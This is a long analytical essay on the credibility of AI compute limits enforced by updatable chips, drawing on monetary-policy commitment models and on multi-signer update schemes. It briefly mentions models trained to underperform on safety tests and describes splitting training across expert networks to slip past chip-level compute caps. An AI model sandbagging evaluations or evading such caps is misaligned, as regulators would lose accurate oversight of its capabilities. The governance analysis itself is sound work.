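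This is because a quadratic cost is almost zero for a small first step. With k at 3, an overshoot of 0.1 brings A a surprise gain of 0.4 at a total cost of 0.02. A quadratic cost therefore restrains large amendments but allows small ones. Under a fixed cost of 8, the same overshoot would have a total cost of more than 8. That blocks small amendments, but a holder who does incur the fixed cost has no reason to stop short of the full overshoot of 4.

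Rotondi reports that Jensen made his choice because a small change to a complex set of regulations should cost less than a large one. Rotondi also notes that Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model captures the alternative, a mostly fixed cost. Changing the rules on chips would probably involve both kinds of cost. Gathering the signers and testing new code takes about as much work for a 1 percent increase as for a tenfold one, but B's reaction would depend on the size of the increase.

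In the simple model, adding a quadratic cost reduces the fixed cost needed to keep the rule at zero. A's gain from its best amendment, after the quadratic cost, is 8/(1 + k), and any fixed cost at least that large is enough. With k at 3, the fixed cost has to be only 2, compared with 8 without a quadratic cost. Jensen's result therefore doesn't rule out relying on amendment costs, but it does give designers a reason to attach a fixed cost to even the smallest loosening.

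Bilbiie also warns about gradual change. In one version of his model, the government's cost of changing the contract depends on how far it moves from last period's contract, not on the original. The government then keeps only a fixed fraction of the penalty each period, so the penalty shrinks towards zero. If the fraction is 90 percent, about 28 percent of the penalty is left after twelve periods. Bilbiie concludes that reappointment costs "merely postpone" the problem.

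A's limit could weaken in the same way if everyone judged each update against the version before it. When Bilbiie instead measures the cost from the original contract, the penalty is too weak from the start but does not keep shrinking. B should therefore compare every new limit with the one A first promised.

Jensen also finds that reappointment costs can make the best policy harder to sustain when the government and the public interact repeatedly. The government then holds back partly because cheating would lead the public to expect high inflation in the next period. Rotondi explains that amendment costs soften this punishment by keeping inflation fairly low even after trust has broken down. The costs also reduce the gain from cheating, but by less.

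If A's chips would hold its overshoot to 1 in the worst case, B's threat to stop trusting A is a much weaker deterrent. A partly effective lock can therefore weaken the restraint that A's promise alone provided.

### The replies to Jensen

Driffill and Rotondi (2006) answered Jensen in a comment, also titled *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*. They propose that the government announce a heavier penalty than it needs. The public expects zero inflation, and the government then eases the penalty to the level that produces zero inflation. The government's loss from changing the penalty grows with the square of the change, so easing it any further would add a large loss.

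The disagreement can be put in numbers. Let β be the weight the government gives to the next period relative to the present one, and φ the weight it gives to reappointment costs. Let Λ be a number above 1 that rises with how much surprise inflation affects output and how much the government values output. Zero inflation is sustainable if β is at or above a threshold. The figures below assume Λ = 1.5 and φ = 1.

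| Arrangement | Threshold for β | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The government sets policy itself | 1/Λ | 0.67 |
| Delegation as Jensen models it | (1 + φΛ²) / (Λ(1 + φΛ)) | 0.87 |
| Delegation with a heavier announced penalty | 1 / (Λ(1 + φΛ)) | 0.27 |

A lower threshold means less patient governments can keep the promise. On these figures, Driffill and Rotondi's formulas imply an announced penalty about 46 percent heavier than the one the government applies.

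The equivalent for A would be to lock its chips at a limit well below the one B needs, then raise the limit to the agreed level through an update that both sides expect. This is possible but awkward. The government in the model has to make its costly adjustment in every period, even when it behaves well. B would have to treat some loosening updates as routine, which could make it slower to notice one that isn't.

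In his earlier paper, Rotondi relied on the central banker's reputation instead. Suppose the banker announces zero inflation and would stick to it even if the government changed the contract. The government would then lose something and gain nothing by changing the contract, so it keeps the contract as it is. The weight on reappointment costs doesn't have to be infinite for this to work. Under his assumptions, a weight of 0.5 is always enough.

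This answers Jensen, whose banker does what is best for himself in each period. But it helps B only if the keyholder would refuse to loosen the limit under pressure from A. The model assumes such firmness under known conditions, and without it a modest amendment cost may not be enough.

Other economists found an advantage in relocating the temptation. Rotondi describes models by al-Nowaihi and Levine and by Herrendorf in which the public cannot fully observe policy but can see the terms on which the government has delegated it. A promise is then easier to believe because the government is tempted to change something visible rather than something hidden. Jensen objected that the advantage comes from transparency, not delegation, but that distinction need not matter to B. B cannot easily see A's training runs from outside, but attestation can show B that A's chips have accepted a new rule.

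### Delegation when the best rule may change

McCallum objected that a government unable to commit to a policy will be equally unable to commit to an institution. Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, accepts this and gives policies and institutions the same commitment technology. In his model, a government promises to pay a firm for completing a public project, but once the project is complete, the government would rather not pay.

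The government can write the promise into an administrative rule, a law or a constitution. A more demanding form costs more to adopt, and reversing it costs the same amount again. The firm believes the promise only if the cost of reversal is at least as high as the burden of paying.

If the right payment is known from the start, delegating the decision to an official changes nothing, as McCallum thought. Delegation helps when the project's value is uncertain. The official can pay less for a project that turns out to be worth little, while the law still protects the firm against the government's refusal to pay. Because the government wastes less on bad projects, it is willing to choose a stronger and more expensive form of commitment.

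For A, this means an outside keyholder adds little if everyone already knows the right limit for the year. It could add more if new evidence might call for a change, because A may accept a much harder amendment procedure when somebody can still correct mistakes within it. However, Perino assumes that the official does not share the government's temptation. He shows why a government would want such an official but not how to find one.

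### How much a partial commitment is worth

In the simple model, A's benefit falls in proportion to the chance of amendment. More detailed models differ on whether most of the benefit comes at low credibility or only as credibility approaches certainty.

Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, assume that a new central banker may take over in any quarter, with a fixed probability that the public knows. Each banker keeps her own promises but drops her predecessor's. In their model, which leaves out the constant temptation to inflate, commitment helps when a shock pushes prices up. A believable promise to keep policy tight for longer lowers expected inflation at once, so the bank can bring inflation down with a milder recession. Once the shock has passed, however, the bank would rather abandon the tight policy.

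They calculated how much of the gain from full commitment survives for different average lengths of commitment. The table adds the probability that each commitment lasts a full year, which is closer to what B wants to know.

| Weight on output relative to inflation | Average life, in quarters | Chance of lasting a year | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 6% | 39% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 20% | 57% |
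| 0.05 | 6 | 48% | 78% |
| 0.05 | 14 | 74% | 90% |
| 1 | 4 | 32% | 29% |
| 1 | 8 | 59% | 52% |
| 1 | 19 | 81% | 76% |
| 1 | 50 | 92% | 90% |

When output has a low weight, as in the main case, a commitment with about an even chance of lasting the year delivers more than three quarters of the gain. This strongly supports the view that a rule can be useful without being permanent. When output and inflation have equal weight, the share of the gain stays close to the commitment's chance of lasting a year, much as in the simple model.

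Debortoli and Nunes, in *Loose Commitment*, found a less encouraging pattern for taxes. A government wants to promise low taxes on capital so that people will invest, but once the capital exists, it has a reason to tax it. In their model, the average capital tax is zero with full commitment and 18.7 percent with none. If each year's promise has a 75 percent chance of surviving, the tax falls only to 13.1 percent, about 30 percent of the way to zero.

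Most of the welfare gain from commitment also comes from raising a promise's chance of survival when that chance is already high. Going from no commitment to full commitment is worth as much to households as a 3.65 percent rise in private consumption, but a promise with a 25 percent chance of surviving each year brings only 13 percent of that gain.

Part of the explanation may be how far ahead people have to look. A machine earns its return over many years, and a promise with a 75 percent chance of surviving each year has about a 6 percent chance of surviving ten. But Debortoli and Nunes tried an annual version of the monetary model and a version in which past inflation affects the present, and most of the difference remained in both. They suggest that monetary and fiscal policy may simply differ in this respect.

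Neither model is about chips, so B can't use these results to set its own threshold. But they suggest that B should consider how quickly it could reverse its slowdown. A limit with a moderate chance of lasting may be quite valuable if B only has to postpone a few training runs, but B needs a much more dependable one if it has to cancel a data centre that would take three years to replace.

As a rough measure of how often governments keep their word, Debortoli and Nunes also cite a 1987 study by Rallings, which found that governments carried out 63 percent of manifesto pledges in Britain and 71 percent in Canada. They think these figures probably overstate how often governments keep promises they are tempted to break, because many pledges involve no such temptation.

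The promiser also has some control over the chance that it will keep its promise. When Debortoli and Nunes let that chance rise with the country's stock of capital, the government in their model cut capital taxes to encourage investment. The average chance of keeping a promise was 74 percent, compared with 50 percent in their benchmark version. A holder that wants B's trust can likewise spend money now to make a later amendment less attractive.

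### The price of doubt in Argentina

Financial markets sometimes price the chance that a government will amend a rule. In 1991, Argentina passed a law that fixed the peso at one US dollar and required the central bank to back the pesos it issued with reserves in dollars or other easily convertible assets. This arrangement, known as a currency board, was a far stronger commitment than a finance minister's word, but the legislature could repeal the law. The currency board lasted until January 2002.

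If lenders had been sure that an Argentine peso would always be worth a dollar, they would have charged the same borrower the same interest rate in either currency. Any extra interest on the peso loan is a currency premium, which compensates lenders for the risk that the peg will break. Schmukler and Servén (2003), in *Pricing Currency Risk Under Currency Boards*, found that this premium was almost always positive in Argentina and Hong Kong, and at times very large, even though both boards were supposed to be rigid.

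Suppose a one-year peso loan pays a premium of 5 percentage points over a dollar loan, and lenders think the peso would lose half its value if the peg broke. If the lenders are risk-neutral, the premium implies that they see about a 10 percent chance of a break within the year. If they expected the peso to lose only a quarter of its value, the same premium would imply a chance of about 20 percent. Lenders who dislike risk also demand extra interest for bearing it, so the true probability could be lower than either figure.

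Whatever the exact probability that the peg would end, borrowers paid for that risk while the peg held. On a loan of a million pesos, a premium of 5 percentage points costs 50,000 pesos a year. This cost corresponds to A's loss of 4 in the model when q is 0.25 and A keeps its limit.

Schmukler and Servén also found that the premium was usually higher for longer loans, which suggests that lenders worried less about the coming weeks than about later years. In turbulent periods the difference disappeared or reversed, as the danger came closer. A constant monthly chance of amendment, like the 3 percent in the earlier example, is therefore a simplification. B may be right to trust A's limit for three months but not for twelve.

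*Accounting for Credibility* (Bocola, Chaumont and colleagues, 2026) treats the chance of amendment as something that changes with events. In its model, a government gives its central bank an inflation target but may later revoke the target to raise revenue by printing money. Whether it does so depends on shocks to public finances and on how much it would lose by going back on its word. The paper uses the model to interpret the histories of Colombia, Chile and the United States. By the same reasoning, B has to keep watching how much A would gain from a higher limit, even if the lock itself never changes.

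Argentina's government tried to make its currency board more credible by making it more expensive to leave. *Living and dying with hard pegs* (De la Torre, Levy Yeyati and Schmukler, 2003) argues that this deepened the crisis once leaving became unavoidable. The board had brought stable prices and more lending, but also widespread borrowing and saving in dollars. Borrowers who earned pesos and owed dollars would be in serious trouble if the peso fell. In the paper's account, there was first a run on the currency and the banks, and then the government abandoned the board and defaulted on its debt.

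The model with a fixed cost shows the same danger. Suppose a holder raises its amendment cost to 20, above the usual gain of 8. If an emergency then doubles the value of surprise, b, from 4 to 8, the gain from amending rises to 32. The holder amends anyway and also incurs the cost of 20.

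## The case for keeping commitments amendable

Supporters of amendable commitments can point to Argentina, whose government made its currency peg harder to leave and then had to leave it anyway. They think a rule that nobody can change is either not worth making or will not last. On this view, A and B should look for the right amount of revision, which is usually more than none.

One argument for amendability is that A might accept a limit it could revise in an emergency but refuse one it could not. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, observe that a stronger commitment carries a heavier penalty if broken, which is a key reason policymakers avoid strong ones. If A refused, B would have only A's word, which is 40 percent credible on the sceptic's figures. An amendable lock that is 80 percent credible can therefore be worth having if the alternative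 is no lock.

### From Simons to Kydland and Prescott

The debate over fixed rules for money is much older than Kydland and Prescott. In *Rules Versus Discretion*, Carlson (1988) describes bills from the 1920s that would have made stable prices an explicit duty of the Federal Reserve. He credits Henry Simons with starting the case for rules that economists came to call the Chicago view. In a 1936 article, Simons contrasted two options for lawmakers, who could give the monetary authority specific duties under fixed rules or give it a general goal and wide powers. Simons preferred fixed rules, and ideally a fixed quantity of money.

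He saw that this would fail if people kept changing how fast they spent their money. His ideal rule therefore needed a different financial system, in which banks held full reserves against demand deposits and nobody could sign contracts for fixed sums of money. He expected such reforms to take decades, so in the meantime he settled for a rule that prices should be stable, which left the authority to decide how to keep them stable.

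A's limit has the same weakness. A cap of 10^26 operations restrains A's models only while a given amount of computation produces roughly the same capability. If better algorithms achieve the same result with a third of the computation by autumn, a cap that was right in January will be too loose.

Milton Friedman eventually stopped calling for wholesale reform and argued for a constant rate of money growth. Monetary policy takes effect after long and variable delays, so he expected well-meant corrections to come at the wrong time more often than not. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* summarizes his reasoning that steady growth would at least stop monetary policy from doing harm.

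Fischer (1988) points out that until 1977 discretion seemed at least as good as any rule, because a policymaker who was free to choose could always do what the rule would have required. Kydland and Prescott then showed that rules can do better, because a promise people believe changes what they do in advance, which good conduct without a promise cannot do.

Their example assumed, however, that the policymaker controls inflation exactly. Carlson notes that once the model includes unpredictable disturbances, a fixed commitment no longer always beats discretion. It still removes the temptation to inflate, but it also prevents the policymaker from responding usefully to the disturbances.

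### Responding to events and rewriting the rule

Arguments for flexibility often confuse whether a rule responds to circumstances with whether its maker can replace it. These are separate properties, and A's limit could have both, neither, or only one of them.

| | Nobody can rewrite it | The holder can rewrite it |
|---|---|---|
| **Same limit in all conditions** | 10^26 for twelve months | 10^26 until the holder signs another number |
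| **Limit depends on conditions** | 10^26, or twice that for a model that passes a set safety test | The same formula, until the holder signs another |

The formula in the lower left cell gives A some flexibility without giving the holder any discretion. B can read it in advance and work out what A may do in each case.

The first fallacy McCallum identifies, which concerns this distinction, is the belief that a central bank with no means of binding itself must produce too much inflation, so society has to give up flexibility to get commitment. *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* argues that the average rate of money creation has no functional connection with how strongly the bank responds to disturbances.

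A's overshoot can be written as m + r × s, where s is a shock that averages zero, r is the strength of the response to it, and m is the part that doesn't depend on events. The average overshoot is m for any r. For example, if s is +4 in half of all months and −4 in the other half, a rule with m = 0 and r = 0.5 lets A go 2 over the limit in the first half and makes it stay 2 under in the second, so B faces no overshoot on average.

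The algebra shows that such conduct is possible, but B also needs a reason to expect it. McCallum (1996), in *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?*, accepts that central bankers would like lower unemployment than the economy can sustain. He suggests the Federal Reserve would have preferred average unemployment of 4.0 to 4.5 percent over 5.5 to 6.0 percent if this brought no inflation. But he thinks thoughtful central bankers realise that repeated attempts to surprise the public fail on average, and so avoid making them while still responding to shocks.

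This is less reassuring between rivals. A central bank deals with the same public year after year, but A may need to surprise B only once to gain a permanent lead.

A rule that responds to conditions can be specific enough for outsiders to check. Under a formula that the economist John Taylor published in 1993, the central bank raises interest rates when inflation or output is above target. McCallum compared the formula's rates with actual American rates and found that, from the start of 1974 until late 1980, the formula always called for a rate at least 3 percentage points higher than the actual one. In early 1980 the gap exceeded 10 points for a while. The Federal Reserve had not promised to follow the formula, which did not yet exist, but an observer who had it could have seen the departure.

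A more responsive policy can be harder to monitor. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) compares a central bank that fixes its exchange rate with one that targets money growth. The public sees any change in the exchange rate at once. It can judge money growth only from inflation, which also moves for other reasons, so it will sometimes punish an honest bank for bad luck. Fixing the exchange rate can therefore be better even if it controls inflation less closely.

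Evidence from politics suggests that policies can be both credible and adaptable. Political scientists often assume that a country with more veto players (actors who must consent to a policy change) keeps its promises better but adapts worse. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* (Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein, 2010) found no such trade-off across countries after allowing for income, region and legal tradition. The paper describes Chile's policies as both more credible than Argentina's and quicker to adjust to shocks.

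These are correlations, and a well-governed country may simply do better at everything. But Tommasi and colleagues also give a mechanism. In their two-period model, politicians can make today's policy impossible to change tomorrow, but they have less reason to if they expect to have a vote tomorrow. By the same logic, B would insist less on a frozen limit if it were sure of a say in any amendment.

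The larger obstacle to a responsive rule on A's chips is that somebody has to write its conditions in advance, in terms a chip can check. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices could test a model during training and stop the run if it fails. They also warn that developers might train models to underperform on such tests, and that many safety properties still lack definitions precise enough for a chip to apply.

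Carlson makes a similar point about monetary policy. If economists had a stable model for forecasting the demand for money, the Federal Reserve could commit itself to a rule based on the forecast, which would give it flexibility without discretion. They had no such model, so he thought the rule infeasible. Without a workable formula, flexibility requires that someone be able to set the rule aside.

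### An escape clause at a price

Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model gives a government that power and attaches a cost to it. The model works in four steps.

1. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and fixes a cost that it must pay to override her.
2. The public forms its expectations and sets wages.
3. A shock hits the economy.
4. The banker chooses a policy. The government accepts it or pays the cost and imposes its own.

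The government never actually overrides the banker. After a small shock, her choice is close enough to the government's that it would lose more than it gained by overriding her. After a large one, she knows that the government would otherwise override her, so she gives way just far enough to prevent it.

The earlier inflation model can show why this helps. Suppose that one month in twenty is an emergency, such as a sudden need for a stronger model to defend computer networks. The value of surprise, b, is 4 in an ordinary month and 20 in an emergency. Overriding the limit lowers the payoff by 8.

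If the keyholder permits an overshoot of π, A gains (b − π)²/2 by overriding the limit. In an ordinary month, b is 4 and the keyholder permits no overshoot, so A would gain 4²/2 = 8. That is no more than the cost of overriding, so A leaves the limit alone. In an emergency, b is 20, and A would gain 20²/2 = 200 if no overshoot were permitted. The keyholder therefore permits an overshoot of 16, which reduces A's gain from overriding to 4²/2 = 8.

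| Arrangement | Ordinary overshoot | Emergency overshoot | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A changes it freely | 4 | 20 | 5.44 |
| A changes it at a cost of 8 | 0 | 20 | −4.80 |
| The keyholder gives way to avoid an override | 0 | 16 | −5.76 |

A negative loss is a gain, so both versions of the escape clause do better than both the frozen limit and full discretion. The best possible plan in this model, written with complete knowledge of b, has an average loss of −6.08. The fourth arrangement achieves about 95 percent of that gain without a formula for recognising emergencies.

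Making A pay to change the limit also means that B doesn't have to judge whether an emergency is real, because A will pay only if the change is worth more than the price. A would gain nothing by claiming an emergency in an ordinary month.

This depends on b being much higher in emergencies than in ordinary months. If b rose to 6 in ordinary months, A would gain 18 by overriding a limit of zero overshoot, and the keyholder would have to allow an overshoot of 2 every month. A price that A and B set in January could then be too low by July.

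A bigger difficulty for B is that it gets nothing from A's emergency run unless the two share the emergency, and it may lose a great deal. In Lohmann's setting, by contrast, the government and the public both benefit when policy responds to a severe shock. B would have reason to accept the clause if A paid the price to B as compensation, or if the clause covered only dangers to both of them, such as a third developer racing ahead.

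### When only A knows how great the need is

Sometimes A and B cannot set a fee for exceeding the limit, perhaps because no court would collect it. They can then decide only which choices to allow A to make. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2003) works out the best rule for this situation.

Their main example is a person saving for retirement who will later learn how urgently she needs money but will also be tempted to spend too much. They extend it to governments, which know more than citizens about the value of public services but overvalue spending. In the chip example, A knows how useful a larger run would be this month but gives that use more weight than A and B agreed it should have.

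Let θ be the true need, and let β, between 0 and 1, measure A's restraint. A behaves as if the need were θ/β. With β at 0.8, A exaggerates every need by 25 percent. Only A sees θ, so A can always claim a high need. If an outsider could verify θ, the parties could write it into the rule.

With only two possible needs, the best rule depends on their ratio. Suppose the lower need is two thirds of the higher one. The best rule then lets A choose differently in the two cases if β is above two thirds. If β is below two thirds, it allows A only one choice, because the temptation outweighs the value of the information.

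With a continuous range of needs, the best rule always includes a cap. Suppose the need, θ, is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1.5, and β is 0.8. If θ is above 1.2, A asks for more than even a need of 1.5 would justify. Letting A go further in those cases cannot help, so the rule should treat them all alike.

The best cap is tighter than that. It binds for all needs at or above θp, where θp/β equals the average of those needs, so the capped amount is right for the average case that reaches the cap. The formula gives these results for the same range of needs.

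| Restraint, β | Need at which the cap binds | Share of cases at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 100% |

The stronger the temptation, the tighter the cap should be, and at β = 0.5 the rule leaves A no choice. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) reaches a matching result for a central bank with private information. It finds that lawmakers should cap inflation and give the bank less discretion the worse its time inconsistency is.

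A simple cap is not always the whole of the best rule. Let F(θ) be the share of needs at or below θ, and f(θ) the density of needs at θ. Amador and colleagues prove that a cap alone is best exactly when

F(θ) + (1 − β) × θ × f(θ)

keeps rising up to the point where the cap binds. In practice, this means that higher needs must not become rare too abruptly. With β at 0.8, the density may fall by up to 6 percent for each 1 percent increase in need.

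If the density falls faster, the parties can do better by also forbidding a band of choices in the middle. A would then move to either end of the band. This helps the agreement when A moves down and hurts it when A moves up, and A moves down in more cases when the density falls steeply.

A's limit of 10^26 operations is already a cap, so A can train any model below it without an update channel. The result therefore supports scepticism about update channels more than it might first appear to, because wanting flexibility is not in itself a reason to let anyone raise the limit.

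The calculation assumes, however, that the parties know the range of possible needs. Amador and colleagues show how much the best rule can depend on this, using a Pareto distribution, which has no upper bound. With β at 0.8, the best rule leaves A no choice if about 1.6 percent of needs are more than twice the minimum, but has no cap at all if about 6.3 percent are. A and B could hardly tell those cases apart when they sign, since AI has few precedents. Halac and Yared, who extend the analysis to shocks that persist, similarly note that a fiscal constitution cannot prescribe a response to every contingency. The better case for an update channel is that the parties may have misjudged what could happen.

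### Flaws in code that nobody can update

Engineers want updates for a more practical reason. A rule that cannot be updated holds only if the code enforcing it is correct, and if that code has a bug, nobody can fix it.

The original plan for flexHEG assumed a device with no software bugs. Petrie and colleagues think nobody could justify such trust in a technology before people have used it widely. They give the same warning about baseline rulesets, the minimal permissions a chip might fall back on if its licence expired. It would be hard to make owners update these rulesets, so engineers could not reliably fix a loophole in them.

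Code can also work as intended and still fail to serve the rule's purpose. Petrie and colleagues describe how a developer could exploit a mixture of experts, a system of several neural networks that each handle some of the inputs. The networks exchange little information, so a chip that trains one of them may be unable to detect that the network is part of a larger system. A could train eight such networks with 10^26 operations each, and every chip would report that A had kept to its limit.

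Eight separate networks would probably be less capable than a single model trained with the same total computation. Petrie and colleagues expect compute limits to remain useful if regulators adjust them for such tricks. But if the chips' rules couldn't be updated, B could discover the trick in month three and have no response except to speed up again.

Updates make a commitment more credible if they remove more risk than they add. Suppose A has a 2 percent chance each month of finding a way around frozen code. The limit then has a 78 percent chance of lasting the year. Now suppose regular patches reduce the chance of a bypass to 5 percent for the whole year, but the holder of the update key has a 1 percent chance each month of loosening the rule. The chance that the limit lasts the year is then 0.95 × 0.99^12, or about 84 percent, so the updatable chip is more credible.

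If the holder has a 3 percent chance of giving in each month, credibility falls to 66 percent, and the frozen chip is better. The two are equally credible if the holder has about a 17 percent chance of giving in over the year. These figures are invented, but for any device, B should prefer an update channel only if patches remove more risk than the holder adds.

Stokey gives a reason to worry about the holder of an update channel even if today's managers are trustworthy. In her model, far-sighted and short-sighted governments take office at random. If short-sighted ones are likely enough, a simple rule that is hard to change is worth having, because it restrains them a great deal and does little harm when far-sighted ones are in office. She thinks many of the worst policy mistakes come from incompetence or pressure by special interests rather than from time inconsistency. An update channel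 therefore exposes B to bad judgment by every future holder, as well as to the holder's temptation to renege.

### Every lock wears out

Defenders of amendment also argue that the sceptic's objection applies to chips that cannot be updated. If a way out is enough to cancel a commitment, these chips commit nobody either, because chips wear out and their owners replace them. Petrie and colleagues concede that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing unrestricted ones again, so that even jointly enforced rules could not bind it permanently.

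The sceptic can answer that speed matters. The holder of the signing key can sign an update in minutes and loosen the limit on every chip that receives it. Replacing the chips takes factory capacity and time, and B may notice. Hobbes wrote of someone who can free himself whenever he wants, but a state that needs two years to build new chips cannot escape a twelve-month limit by replacing them.

This answer is good, but it changes the sceptic's position. The sceptic first claimed that a rule doesn't bind anyone who can lift it, but now accepts that a commitment stays largely intact if the way out is slow or conspicuous. An update procedure could in principle be slow and conspicuous too.

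Replacing hardware can also be quick, since a company can buy accelerators, though a state may have to build factories. Suppose A needs 50,000 unrestricted chips for its oversized run. If 5,000 were delivered each month, A would need ten months to collect them, and B could use most of that time to speed up if it saw them arrive. But if A could rent the same number from a cloud provider next week, the locks on its own chips would hardly delay it. Petrie and colleagues therefore expect an international agreement to need monitoring of chip factories and a register of powerful chips.

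A fixed-term lock with early renewal lets the parties correct a limit at each renewal but prevents anyone from lifting it in between. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each party could promise to renew its lock some time before the old one expires. If party A's twelve-month lock came up for renewal after nine months and A declined, party B would have three months to prepare while the old limit still held. A shorter term would let them correct mistakes sooner, but B could not plan as far ahead.

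## Whether several keyholders will refuse a bad update

K-of-n approval can make an update harder for A to obtain by dividing the power to sign it among several keyholders. If an update needs three signatures out of five, A has to persuade three keyholders instead of one chip maker. B then has to judge how likely the keyholders are to approve an update that harms B.

### How a device counts signatures

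Petrie and Aarne set out the check in a few lines of pseudocode. The device stores a list of the n authorized signers and k, the number of signatures an update needs. It goes through the signatures on a new update one by one, skipping any from unlisted signers and any second signature from the same signer, and tests whether each of the others is valid. It accepts the update as soon as it has k valid signatures, and rejects it if it runs out of signatures first.

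There is no way to vote against an update. A keyholder refuses by not signing, so a lost key or an unanswered email has the same effect as a refusal. An update fails when n − k + 1 keyholders refuse. With three signatures needed out of five, two refusals still leave three possible signers, and it takes a third to block the update. (*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the number as n − k, which is one too few.)

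The pseudocode doesn't check dates either. A signature on a particular file stays valid, so A could obtain one in March, another in June and a third in October, after a keyholder's management has changed. Rollback protection would stop this only if the device had installed a newer version in the meantime. B therefore needs to know how likely each keyholder is to sign a bad update at any point in the year.

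Petrie and Aarne also suggest different thresholds for different updates. New code for the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change a number in a settings file within a fixed range. A's limit is such a number. If new code needs five signatures but raising the limit from 10^26 to 10^27 needs only two, B's assurance that the limit will hold depends on the two-signature threshold. The same is true if two signatures are enough to change k or the list of signers.

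### Who has to refuse

Suppose the five keyholders are A, its chip maker, its government, an auditor that A pays, and B. If three or four signatures are enough, A and its allies can raise the limit without B. B has a veto only if all five must sign. But if B's government held the auditor's key, B's side would have two keys and could block any update that needed four signatures.

If an update needs signatures from k of n keyholders, the credibility of A's promise depends on whether at least n − k + 1 of them would lose from the change and are free to refuse it. A is not bound if its allies hold all the keys, even if there are fifty keyholders. If every update needs B's signature, A is bound until B releases it.

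Adding keyholders does little by itself to stop a bad update, because A can pay them to sign, just as the other side could pay Schelling's third party to cancel a bet. In the earlier example, a higher limit was worth $500 million to A, and signing would cost the chip maker $50 million in lost goodwill. Suppose each of five keyholders would lose $50 million by signing. A would have to pay at least $150 million for three signatures or $250 million for all five, and either total is less than the higher limit is worth. B would be better protected by one required signer who stood to lose $600 million than by the four extra keyholders, because that signature would cost A more than the higher limit is worth.

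Even keyholders who would lose from an update may sign it if they think their refusal would make no difference. Suppose a higher limit would cost each of the five $200 million, and A offers each of them $10 million to sign. If all five must sign, any one of them can save itself $200 million by refusing, so A's offer is too low. If three signatures are enough and a keyholder expects three of the others to sign, refusing saves it nothing, while signing earns it $10 million. If all five reason this way, A gets its update for $50 million, although the update costs the keyholders $1 billion in total.

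A keyholder must also be able to refuse, but a government may order it to sign, or a thief may copy its key. The device counts a signature made under coercion or with a stolen key like any other.

### Five keys in numbers

Suppose each of five keyholders has a 20 percent chance of signing a bad update at some point in the year, and they decide independently. If an update needs three signatures, ten different trios could approve it. The chance that exactly three keyholders sign is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.1 percent. Adding the chances that four or five sign brings the total to 5.8 percent.

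It is optimistic to treat the five keyholders as independent, because the same law could apply to all of them or the same flawed software could protect their keys. The fourth column below adds a 5 percent chance that somebody captures all five together. The last column covers an update that everyone should sign, such as a patch, and assumes that each keyholder wrongly refuses 10 percent of the time.

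| Signatures needed | Refusals that block | Bad update passes, independent keyholders | Bad update passes, with possible joint capture | Needed update passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 67% | 69% | almost 100% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 26% | 30% | almost 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 5.8% | 10.5% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.7% | 5.6% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 59% |

A single keyholder with the same 20 percent chance of signing a bad update would be safer than five keyholders if only one or two signatures were required, because A could approach all five and would need only the one or two easiest to persuade.

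If the keyholders act independently, requiring five signatures instead of three makes a bad update about 180 times less likely. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that all of them are captured together, the extra signatures only halve the risk. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from joint capture, and adding a sixth or seventh keyholder open to the same pressure would not reduce it. B would learn more by finding out what could influence all the keyholders at once than by refining its estimate for each one.

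Expiring signatures would help against separate lapses but would not make joint capture any less likely. Suppose each keyholder's 20 percent chance is spread evenly over twelve months, and being willing one month doesn't make a keyholder more likely to be willing the next. If all three signatures had to come in the same month, the 5.8 percent chance would fall below 0.1 percent.

Wrongly refused patches also reduce credibility. In the earlier example, A had about a 22 percent chance of getting around unpatched code within the year, and regular patches cut this to 5 percent. Suppose the patches go through together or not at all, and need the same signatures as any other update. Allowing for joint capture, the limit then has about an 85 percent chance of lasting the year if three signatures are needed, 88 percent with four and 84 percent with five. The fifth signature adds less safety than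 is lost through blocked patches. All three figures are above the 78 percent for code that nobody can update and the 75 percent that B needed before slowing down.

These probabilities are invented, and different ones could easily change the ranking. But the example shows that shared consent can make a promise believable to B even when every keyholder is fairly weak, provided the keyholders do not all fail together.

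### The flexHEG approvers

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that all members of a small group of approvers must sign each update. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs. Smaller states could act together as one approver, which would give them a reason to join.

Requiring unanimous approval protects whatever rule is already in force. A new restriction needs the consent of the approver least worried about AI, so according to the proposal, the most risk-tolerant approver will largely determine how cautious the system is. Adding approvers makes this worse and slows every decision. Loosening a rule requires the most cautious approver to agree. Since B mainly fears a looser rule, unanimity suits B as long as the initial limit was strict enough.

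The alternative is a vote in which some states have more votes than others, and even a large multinational company might bargain for a share. If a state cannot block an update alone, the other voters could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly that state uses, perhaps to make it share its technology. The proposal predicts that major states will insist on enough votes to block new rules, which would in effect make their approval necessary.

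That helps B if B is a major state, because the parties with the most to lose would also have the leverage to demand a veto at the start. A company or a small state might have to rely on the veto of another party, whose interests could differ from its own by month seven.

Besides protecting B, a veto can give it leverage over A. If A needs a patch in month six, B could refuse to sign until A accepts a lower limit. Because flexHEG updates expire, a refusal could eventually stop chips from working. Letting a smaller group extend the current version only partly solves this, because if an extension takes a majority of three approvers, two of them can still make demands of the third. Some people might welcome such leverage, for instance as a way to force a fairer sharing of AI's benefits, but it might lead A to refuse B a veto.

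### A cheat with a veto

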